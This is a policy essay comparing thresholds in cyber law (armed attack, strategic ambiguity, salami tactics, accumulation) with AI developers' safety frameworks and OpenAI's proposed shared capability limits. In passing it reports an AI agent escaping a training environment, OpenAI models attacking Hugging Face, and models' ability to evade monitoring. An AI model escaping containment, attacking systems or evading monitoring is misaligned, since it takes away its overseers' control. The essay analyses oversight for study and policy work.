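Some words imply different levels of severity in different fields. In Article 51 of the UN Charter, an armed attack is a use of force grave enough to justify self-defence. In the law on how wars may be fought, an "attack" is any act of violence against the enemy, so one rifle shot is enough. Computer security staff use the word for any attempt to break into a system. A minister who condemns "an attack on our country" after a data theft may mean it only in the computer security sense, but a foreign government could take the statement as a claim to the right of self-defence.

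OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has a similar problem. It depends partly on how quickly the company achieves a "generational" improvement, which could mean the next product in a series or a gain of a certain size. A company could speed up in the first sense but not the second by giving new names to smaller improvements. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define the term operationally or provide a way to compare one release with another. Defining the term would easily fix this, just as Anthropic fixed its own threshold by clarifying it.

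Other words have one meaning but no exact boundary. Singapore's example of an armed attack, a "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure, clearly excludes an outage of an hour and includes one of a year, but there is no particular day in between when an outage becomes long-term. Only a number can make the boundary exact, and any number is a little arbitrary.

The acceleration in OpenAI's threshold must last "several months", which is also imprecise. By the critique's calculation, about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold triggers, which would take about seven months at five times the normal pace. If "several" means three, the figure falls to 15 months' worth, a difference of almost two years of progress. The critique instead proposes halting development when a model's time horizon reaches two months. METR defines this horizon as the length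 of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Two months is just as arbitrary as "several", but it would be clear when a model had reached it, provided that somebody could build long enough tests.

A rule can also be unclear because the people who made it disagreed. The UN working group on cyber operations dropped a sentence on when such operations amount to force, because some states objected. Its members knew how to write the sentence, but they could all accept the final report only because it left the question open. AI developers are in a similar position over shared limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that developers have agreed in a White House accord to establish safety standards. But OpenAI favours a measure of how well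 models predict text, while Anthropic has said it prefers testing what models can do. Better drafting can't resolve this disagreement, so the parties have to negotiate, or somebody with authority over them has to decide.

Finally, whoever sets a threshold may know where it is but withhold it to influence how others behave. In 2014, NATO's members declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, and that they would decide case by case. In 2018, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the level of attack that would provoke a response must remain "purposefully vague". An AI developer that monitors its customers for misuse has a similar reason not to publish how many suspicious requests will get an account closed.

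Unclear thresholds and deliberately unstated ones overlap, and outsiders can't always tell them apart. NATO's members disagree about whether an attack without physical damage can be an armed attack, so the alliance may be vague partly because its members couldn't agree on a precise threshold. A wish to keep opponents guessing is also a more flattering explanation for vagueness than disagreement.

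### The case for keeping opponents guessing

Advocates of strategic ambiguity argue that a published threshold invites action just below it. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded the South that June. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but it became a standard warning against publishing such limits. Mishra's *Unclear Thresholds for Escalatory Dynamics in Cyberspace Undermine Deterrence* uses the term "Acheson dilemma" for opponents' tendency to attack whatever lies outside the protected area. If a government declared hospitals off limits, for example, an opponent might attack the parking lots near them.

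Publishing the response to each kind of attack can also cause problems, because opponents may use the list to choose attacks that draw a milder response. Mishra calls this the "menu dilemma". If a government responds to ransomware with sanctions but to phishing only by shutting down the campaigns, an opponent has a reason to choose phishing.

A second premise is that rivals fear what they can't predict. The economist Thomas Schelling made the related point that a threat in a nuclear crisis can work by leaving something to chance. A cautious government that doesn't know where the line is will assume it might be low, but a bold or badly informed one may assume it is high. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the opponent's temperament as much as on the secrecy.

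The opponent must also believe that a response will follow, and keeping the threshold secret does nothing to convince them. Opponents have some reason to doubt that a cyberattack will bring a response, since victims have avoided calling even very costly attacks a use of force. Kreps and Schneider's survey and the crisis games they cite also suggest that Americans are reluctant to answer a cyberattack with military force.

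The last premise, that the threshold has to bind someone other than whoever set it, seems too obvious to mention in discussions between states. A government hides its threshold from an adversary, while its own officials may know exactly where it is.

Governments also leave thresholds unstated to keep their own freedom of action. In August 2012 President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" moved or used in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States didn't strike, and accepted a deal requiring Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The deal removed many of them, but critics still concluded that Obama had damaged American credibility by announcing a line and not enforcing it. Politicians avoid this problem when they announce no line and "keep all options on the table", as Senator Angus King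 put it when discussing responses to cyberattacks.

### The case for publishing the line

Mishra, a graduate student in cybersecurity and public policy at Tufts University, argues that ambiguity defeats its own purpose because an opponent can't weigh consequences it can't foresee. The opponent may then cross a line by mistake and provoke a response neither side wanted. The US Defense Department has acknowledged part of this problem. Its 2022 National Defense Strategy, which she quotes, attributes a particularly high risk of inadvertent escalation in cyberspace and outer space to "unclear norms of behavior and escalation thresholds". She complains that the strategy recommends no fix. The United States has warned about unclear thresholds, but the secretary general of an alliance it belongs to has defended them.

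Mishra also argues that ambiguity can paralyse the government that relies on it. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, White House officials worried about a "tit-for-tat" exchange, according to the researcher Jason Healey, and the United States held back. She attributes this partly to the lack of a settled idea of what response would be appropriate.

This example supports private planning more than a public threshold. Officials can agree privately on how to respond to each kind of attack, and Mishra herself thinks the United States has unofficial thresholds. If the government had them in 2016, public ambiguity didn't cause the paralysis, and if it didn't have them, it could have created them in secret. Fear of Russian retaliation might also have held it back even with a published policy.

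Mishra would deal with the Acheson and menu dilemmas by attaching a consequence to every kind of attack. President Biden told Vladimir Putin that sixteen areas of critical infrastructure were off limits. Mishra wants the United States to add that it will defend those areas, and to explain what will happen after attacks on anything else. Attackers could then no longer expect to act freely below the threshold, but the government would have to carry out many more threats. It would also face what she calls the "decision dilemma", whether to threaten physical force over damage to data, for example if hackers interfered with medical devices and patients could die. She accepts that a government might promise too much and proposes "flexible thresholds" as the answer, though these would be at least partly hidden.

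A government can state some of its thresholds and leave others vague. For example, it could announce that it will treat any cyberattack that kills many people as an armed attack, and say less about outages and financial damage. Many national legal positions already take roughly this form, whether or not the governments intended it as a strategy.

There is little good evidence on which side is right. The survey and games mentioned above put people in the position of the victim, so they help to show whether a threatened response is believable, but not how an attacker behaves when it doesn't know where the threshold is. To test that, researchers would need to put players in the attacker's position, publish the threshold in some games and hide it in others, and compare how far the players went. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. No cyberattack has led NATO to invoke Article 5, but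 that might be because vagueness deterred its opponents or because they never wanted a war with NATO.

### A small model

An invented example can at least show when hiding a line should work. An actor chooses the intensity, *x*, of an act, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the worst it can do), and gains *x*. If the act crosses the other side's line, the actor loses 2 with probability *q*, which measures how credible the response is.

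Suppose the other side announces a line at 0.7. The actor can stop there and gain 0.7. If it goes further, it may as well go all the way to 1, for an expected result of 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is the probability that the other side responds. That result is −1 if a response is certain (*q* = 1) and 0.4 if it is doubtful (*q* = 0.3). Both are worse than 0.7, so the actor stops at the line.

Now suppose the line is secret, and the actor thinks the probability that it lies below *x* is *x*². On this assumption the line is about equally likely to be above or below 0.71, so on average it is no stricter than the public one. The actor's expected result is:

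*x* − 2*q* × *x*²

This is highest at *x* = 1/(4*q*), or at 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

| Credibility of the response, *q* | Intensity chosen, line announced at 0.7 | Intensity chosen, line hidden | Chance of crossing the hidden line | Chance of being penalised, line hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 69% | 21% |
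| 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 10% |

The hidden line restrains the actor far more than the announced one when the response is certain, but less when it is doubtful. The two lines restrain the actor equally when *q* is about 0.36. The announced line continues to restrain the actor until *q* falls below 0.15, because crossing a known line exposes the actor to the whole risk of a penalty for at most an extra 0.3. With a hidden line, each further step adds only a little risk.

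In the model, a hidden line also creates a risk of miscalculation. Even when a response is certain, the actor crosses the hidden line about one time in sixteen and suffers the penalty, whereas it never crosses the announced one. Fewer and milder attacks might justify an occasional round of sanctions, but they would not justify a one-in-sixteen chance of a war between nuclear powers.

Real conflicts differ from the model in ways that mostly favour publishing the threshold. A government that has announced a line loses face if it ignores a violation, so the announcement itself may raise *q*. The actor in the model acts only once. An actor that expects to act many times gains more from finding out where the line is, so it has more reason to probe.

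If the model is roughly right, NATO's vagueness makes more sense for attacks that kill people than for attacks that only disrupt services. Opponents have good reason to expect a forceful response to mass deaths, but much less reason to expect one to a power cut or a wave of ransomware, so a secret threshold is unlikely to deter disruptive attacks.

### When the author is the one bound

The last premise of the argument for ambiguity doesn't hold for most AI safety frameworks, because the company that writes the threshold must also obey it. OpenAI doesn't become more cautious by leaving undefined how many hardened systems count as "many". In the model, a company that interprets its own vague threshold can choose *x* first and decide afterwards that the threshold was higher. It then never incurs the penalty, so its best choice is always *x* = 1.

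The other premises also give little support for leaving thresholds vague. A published threshold tempts companies to stay just below it, and vague wording doesn't remove that temptation if the company decides what the words mean. The threatened response is also not very credible, because it is usually that the company will stop its own work. Its investors have no reason to want that, and nobody outside the company can insist on it unless a law or contract requires it.

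An organization that writes its own rule may interpret it in its own favor. In an extreme case from 2021, BlackMatter, a ransomware group that claimed to spare critical infrastructure, attacked New Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa. When the company protested that it was part of the food supply, the group replied that the company produced too little to count as critical. AI developers are legitimate companies and many of their staff take safety seriously, but like BlackMatter, they have a lot to lose from a strict interpretation of their own rules.

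Disputes over vague thresholds have already begun. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI first announced a model at that level, Astra, in September. Both views of the July incident were defensible under the threshold's wording, but only OpenAI's view determined how the incident was classified.

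The self-improvement threshold is even vaguer, and outsiders have had less chance to check it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Thresholds are also underspecified in the company's proposals to government. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law specified preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, far more fully than threshold definitions. This needn't be cynical, since preemption is easier to draft, but OpenAI would get a definite version of the provision it wants and leave others to define the thresholds that would constrain it.

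Deliberate ambiguity is easier to justify when the threshold binds someone other than the party that sets it. A developer has reason to hide its rule for closing suspicious accounts because customers might exploit a published number, and its response is credible because it can close an account at once. A government that keeps its criteria for blocking models private, as the Trump administration was reported to be doing in August 2026, also binds others and can enforce its decisions.

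Even so, the government's case is weak, because it presumably wants developers to build safeguards, not just show restraint, and they can't build to a standard they don't know. Some will spend money on the wrong protections, and others will submit a model and hope it passes. NATO doesn't have this problem, since an adversary can stay within a secret limit by doing nothing.

### Acting early on incomplete evidence

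The best argument for loose wording in a safety framework is that it lets a safety team act on incomplete evidence. A team rarely has complete evidence, and a precise rule could stop it from acting until it does. OpenAI's experts had shown that Astra could attack one browser and one operating system. If OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold as attacks on 50 hardened systems, managers who wanted to keep going could have objected that Astra was 48 systems short. Under the actual wording, OpenAI could tighten its controls as soon as it "could not rule out" that Astra had reached the threshold.

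This is a real advantage, but it depends on who uses the discretion. OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety staff's recommendations, and the same loose wording would have allowed a decision to wait. The company's caution in August is evidence that its staff and leaders were willing to act then, but weaker evidence that the wording will lead to caution when a competitor is about to release a better model.

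A company could keep most of the advantage by setting a precise trigger at which it must act, while letting its safety staff act sooner on weaker evidence. The trigger could be, for example, a time horizon of two months, measured by an independent body. The main risk is that managers would treat the trigger as permission to carry on until they reached it, which is the Acheson dilemma inside a single company. Requiring them to explain in writing why they overruled an earlier warning would reduce that risk without eliminating it.

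### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that would bind its competitors as well as itself. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, company president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) becomes relative to people. The post proposes "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people such systems become, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. It also says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

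OpenAI argues that a cautious developer falls behind its competitors if it acts alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the post doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules.

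As a measure, OpenAI backs perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over a test text:

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

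A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defends the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from getting better at predicting the next token. He published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

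Even this fairly precise quantity isn't straightforward to compare across developers. Mowshowitz points out that they use different data and different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models assign a passage the same overall probability, so that −ln *p* adds up to 260 for both. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 110, the losses are 2.0 and about 2.4, and the perplexities are 7.4 and 10.6. Developers could solve this by measuring loss per character, but they would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

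More seriously, perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly all the progress between those models, including the first models that reason at length before answering. Scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now. But the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

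Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, gives the figures behind the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

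Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

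These objections apply to using perplexity alone, which OpenAI isn't proposing. Pachocki suggested limits that combine loss with other measurements, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to include. Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Using several measures would close some gaps, but developers would have to agree on how to combine them. A company could gain a good deal by manipulating one score if the scores were averaged, but little if crossing any one limit were enough.

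The check on whether people can still monitor a model is even less settled. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves open two separate judgments: where to set the first threshold and what evidence is needed to pass the monitoring check. Reviewers can use a perplexity score to decide when to look more closely, but not to judge whether what they find is good enough. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but readers could conclude that the first threshold has already been crossed or that it is years away, depending on how strict they are.

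In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is close to the truth about the current text. Of the five parts a threshold needs, the post supplies a candidate for the quantity and leaves the line, the evidence, the decider and the consequence unsettled. The criticism is less fair as a judgment of OpenAI's motives, because competitors are unlikely to accept a number that one company picked for all of them, particularly if it lay just beyond that company's next model. OpenAI also chose to publish its scores, to its own disadvantage.

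Strategic ambiguity can't justify leaving these limits open, even though they would bind others. NATO uses ambiguity to make its opponents worry about what it might do, whereas OpenAI wants its competitors to feel safe slowing down. They will only do that if they know what everyone else has agreed to and can check it. If each developer can interpret the limit for itself, the cautious ones will still suspect that the others are pulling ahead.

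Anthropic announced a much more definite rule on the same day as OpenAI's post. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anyone with access to the records can check whether 14 days have passed, but that may be too short a wait, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach.

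Developers may need months to agree on a defensible number for a shared limit, and a bad number adopted in a hurry could be worse than a short delay. But they could agree sooner on an interim rule, for example that nobody will train a model beyond the best score published so far until they have set the first limit. Each developer would then have a reason to finish the negotiations. Under OpenAI's current proposal, a developer that never agrees to a limit can carry on as before.

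## Gradual escalation below a threshold

A threshold can be clear, public and backed by a credible response, and still fail if people apply it to each act separately. Someone can go far beyond it through many small steps, none of which crosses it alone. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on territorial expansion, traces the method's usual name to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader in the late 1940s. He claimed to have made his rivals abandon larger and larger parts of their party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

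*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, illustrates gradual escalation with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, but he isn't yet "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He starts to wade, then goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

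States can do the same because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. A government won't start a war over a few drunken soldiers wandering across its border, so it will always let some violations pass. An intruder can test how much the government will tolerate and call the trespass an accident if it meets resistance. If it meets none, it continues, and each step becomes the accepted starting point for the next.

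Keeping a running total of losses doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a defender loses 2 units with each step and would lose 10 by responding. After ten steps it has lost 20, but if it can't recover those losses and considers only the next step, responding means losing 10 to save 2. It will therefore never respond, even with a perfect record of the total, unless it also counts the later steps that failing to respond would encourage.

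Salami tactics sometimes fail. Schelling thinks that the Soviet Union misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident meant to stay below the American threshold. He suggests that a defender who can't mark every boundary could build a reputation for occasionally reacting to something small, so that the reactions work like "an occasional booby trap placed at random".

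### Campaigns and hidden access

Most cyber operations do limited damage, so a state can run many of them without any counting as a use of force. UN experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion in total. No single theft came close to an armed attack, but the experts reported that the money helped pay for weapons of mass destruction.

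In February 2024 the United States and several allies announced that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because the group's choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage, they judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

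The North Korean thefts added up to a large harm, whereas Volt Typhoon's intrusions had almost no effects. The intrusions score near zero on the scale-and-effects test until somebody uses the access, when the score could jump past the level of an armed attack. A government could instead call the access a threat of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also forbids. But a threat normally counts only if the state communicates it, and Volt Typhoon worked hard to stay hidden. It is also hard to call an attack imminent when the intruder has waited five years.

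### Adding attacks together

The legal doctrine of accumulation of events allows the victim of a series of small attacks to treat them as one armed attack if together they are grave enough.

The International Court of Justice has considered this idea without clearly adopting or rejecting it. In 1986 it had too little information to decide whether incursions from Nicaragua into neighbouring states amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". In the *Oil Platforms* case, it found that the incidents the United States complained of did not amount to an armed attack, "even taken cumulatively". In 2005 it held that Congo wasn't responsible for raids on Uganda by rebels based in Congo, even if the raids could be added together. No state has won on this argument, but the Court probably wouldn't have kept considering incidents together if their combined effect were irrelevant.

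*Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepts the doctrine for cyber operations if the operations are related, the same attacker or several attackers acting in concert carried them out, and their combined scale and effects match those of an armed attack. The victim also needs convincing evidence that these conditions are met. Ten power cuts by one military unit during the same dispute could therefore count together, but not ten power cuts by unconnected criminals.

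France took a similar position in 2019. It holds that cyberattacks below the threshold could together become an armed attack if their accumulated effects are grave enough, or if they accompany a physical armed attack. In either case, the cyberattacks must be coordinated and come from one entity or several acting in concert. Singapore also accepts a series or combination of attacks by the same actor or by actors working together, and Slovenia agrees that small operations may add up to an armed attack. NATO's leaders declared in 2021 that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. Many other states haven't addressed the question.

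The main objection to adding incidents together is that a government could save old incidents and choose when to act on them. Self-defence is meant to stop an attack, not to punish one that has ended. A state that adds twenty incidents together can also claim a right to a larger response than the latest incident would justify. In the 1950s and 1960s, Israel defended several raids on its neighbours as responses to repeated border attacks, and the Security Council condemned some of the raids. The Tallinn conditions don't set a time limit, so an incident from ten years ago might still count if it was related to the latest one.

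Attribution also becomes harder as the series grows. If a victim is 90% sure who carried out each of ten operations, and the judgments are independent, it can be only about 35% sure that the same attacker carried out all ten. The judgments are rarely independent, because shared tools or servers often link several operations. But a mistake about that link would undermine the whole case.

Accumulation also helps only if the harms are of a kind that counts toward the threshold. A hundred data thefts cause no physical damage, so a state that requires physical damage for an armed attack cannot reach that threshold by adding them together. The same is true of Volt Typhoon's intrusions, which have had no effects.

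### Persistent engagement

In 2018, US Cyber Command stopped waiting for opponents to cross a threshold and adopted a strategy of persistent engagement. The strategy draws on work by the political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett. They argue that rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact and make strategic gains through campaigns that never amount to armed attack, so a state that prepares only for a major attack gradually loses ground.

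Under this strategy, American teams search allies' networks for intruders when invited, publish the malware they find and disrupt opponents' operations at their source. During the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread political propaganda. The strategy did not require any single act by the agency to reach a threshold first.

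The objection is that an opponent may see this constant activity as salami tactics too. Both sides can describe each new operation as a reply to the last one, and the strategy doesn't specify how far an exchange should go. Disrupting a hacker's server may also infringe the sovereignty of the country where the server is located. Supporters answer, fairly, that years of such contact have produced little military escalation, but this doesn't show that the strategy works. Some of Volt Typhoon's access dated from early 2019 or before, so it survived most of the strategy's first five years.

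### Red flags

Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by a European think tank, proposes judging what an intruder does as well as what harm results. It lists seven "red flags", any of which should bring a firm response:

- physical harm, injury or death
- widespread psychological harm
- intervention in domestic political processes
- physical disruption or destruction
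- preparation for disrupting civilian services
- preparation of a military battleground
- missing or lost control over an operation

The last three can apply before anyone suffers harm. To recognise preparation for civilian disruption, Interface looks at the target, the tools and how long the intruder keeps access. Access to a power grid is suspicious in itself, as is malware that is built for industrial controls or to which the intruder can easily add a function that wipes data. Long access increases the danger even if the original intruder never acts, because criminals or another state may find the same way in. Several operations together may also raise a flag when none would alone.

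This is the best of the three answers for a case like Volt Typhoon, because a victim can respond when it finds the access. The response can be modest, such as expelling the intruder, naming it publicly or imposing sanctions, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the access was an armed attack.

Interface concedes that it is often impossible to tell whether an intruder intends disruption, partly because the aim can change during an operation. It nevertheless says that disruption is the only possible aim of the intrusions into American energy and water systems. The tools used in those intrusions reveal little about intent, since Volt Typhoon mostly used software already on its victims' computers. Judging intrusions by target alone would also misclassify some ordinary espionage as preparation for disruption. Interface accepts those errors, but a government that responds firmly to espionage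 may provoke the escalation it wanted to avoid.

States may also be unwilling to give up the practice. Interface's own examples include malware placed in Russia's electricity grid, which American newspapers have attributed to the United States. All seven flags carry equal weight, so the list doesn't help a government decide how much more strongly to respond to a destroyed power station than to carelessly abandoned malware.

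### A baseline that moves

AI developers can gradually cross their own thresholds even if no opponent is involved and nobody planned it. The simplest case is a company that compares each model with the previous one.

Uplift is the increase in a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task with a model's help, measured in percentage points. In an example with invented numbers, a company must add safeguards if a release adds more than 5 points of uplift. Each of its ten releases adds 3 points, so the company never has to add safeguards, even though the total increase is 30 points.

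| Release | Uplift over the previous release | Uplift over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |

The trigger never fires if each model is compared with the previous release, even though the models have gained 30 points in total. It fires at the second release if each model is compared with the original baseline instead.

A limit set as a percentage of existing risk would be worse, because each permitted increase would be larger than the last. If every release could add 5% to the current risk, ten releases could raise it by 63% and twenty by 165%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth in risk for this reason. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

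*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT, and its self-improvement thresholds use its researchers and its pace of progress in 2024. For models that might help create novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's baseline is the best AI models of 2023. All these baselines are fixed, but Anthropic's excludes any help the 2023 models already gave.

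Meta's 2025 framework shows how a baseline can leave a threshold with almost no effect. A model reached Meta's critical level only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released models that could help a terrorist equally well, the terrorist could use either one, so neither model would meet a literal reading of the definition.

To measure uplift over a fixed 2021 baseline, researchers need a comparison group that uses no modern AI, which gets harder to arrange as AI spreads into search engines and ordinary software. This measurement also doesn't show how much the latest release adds. Developers should therefore report both the total uplift since 2021 and the increase from the latest release, but apply the trigger to the total.

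### The marginal-risk clause

Even with a fixed baseline for capability, a company can make its safeguards depend on those of its competitors. OpenAI added a clause allowing this in April 2025. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

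The reasoning is sensible up to a point. If terrorists can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model protect few people. OpenAI's conditions are also more demanding than those in most comparable policies.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, doubt that a company could meet the conditions reliably. Companies struggle to assess their own models and know much less about a competitor's model or its hidden safeguards. Terrorists may not know about the less protected model, may find it hard to switch to, or may get more from two models than from either alone. For loss of control, the risks may add up. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second could nearly double the chance that at least one escapes.

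Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's equally capable model blocks 80%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 81% and still be more protective than the rival, although 19 times as many dangerous requests would get through. If another rival then blocked only 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51%. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but it also applies to one change at a time. Williams and colleagues call the slow version of this process a "boiling frog" effect and note that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep".

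Ziosi and colleagues point out that European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Under the regulators' principle, a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art, so the standard can only stay the same or rise. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, the standard can fall towards that of the least careful developer.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions about public announcement and rigorous confirmation don't appear there, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor's release without formally using the clause.

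### Harm spread over many incidents

California's SB 53 counts deaths and damage only within a single incident. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate ransomware attacks that each cost $5 million, the total would be $5 billion, but each attack would be far below the law's $1 billion threshold. A court might treat attacks by one gang as a single incident, but it would be much less likely to do so for attacks by a thousand unrelated criminals.

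Harm from accidents can also add up. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot's health advice contributes to one death a year for every 10 million users. With a billion users, it would contribute to about 100 deaths a year, twice California's threshold of 50, though no single incident would be catastrophic. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, but the company tracks only capabilities whose harms are immediate or impossible to remedy, so gradual harms may still fall outside its thresholds.

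The Tallinn experts' conditions require a common attacker, so they would not help much here. In AI cases, the common factor is often the model or a particular flaw in it. Regulators could therefore add up harms by model and cause, for example over any 12-month period.

Almost any product with a billion users plays some part in many deaths, so a raw total of deaths would mostly identify popular products. It would also ignore the lives a model saves through good advice. Investigators would have to estimate how many of the deaths would have happened without the model, which is difficult when each case looks like an individual tragedy. A cumulative total is therefore better suited to triggering an investigation than to taking a model off the market automatically.

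### Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

A company can also move the threshold. It has good reasons to revise a safety framework, since testing has disproved some guesses in early versions. But if each revision loosens the rules a little and the next one starts from there, the result is the same as with a moving baseline.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 new commitments. Counting every addition as a strengthening lowers that share to about 48%. Each commitment counted equally, whether it was trivial or a promise to pause. AI models did much of the coding, and no human independent of Zhu checked it. The study is therefore better evidence that developers often loosen existing promises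 than that the frameworks have weakened overall.

| Framework | Earlier wording or rule | Later wording or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | Pause scaling or delay release if safety measures fall behind | "Act promptly" to reduce interim risk, with temporary measures allowed |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | Pause training of comparable or stronger models until required security is in place | Delay as needed, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead |
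| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Continue to enable external research and government access | Third-party testing if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | Model "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice 2020–2024 rates | Model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially from "historical rates" |

Anthropic made some of its policy revisions shortly before its models reached the relevant level. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to cover. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole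 policy.

The new policy dropped unconditional promises to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development, and the world may be less safe. It offers to do more if it is confident that other developers are doing the same. Critics can reply that every developer can use this argument, so nobody has to stop first. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", though changing a promise openly before it applies is more honest than breaking it afterwards.

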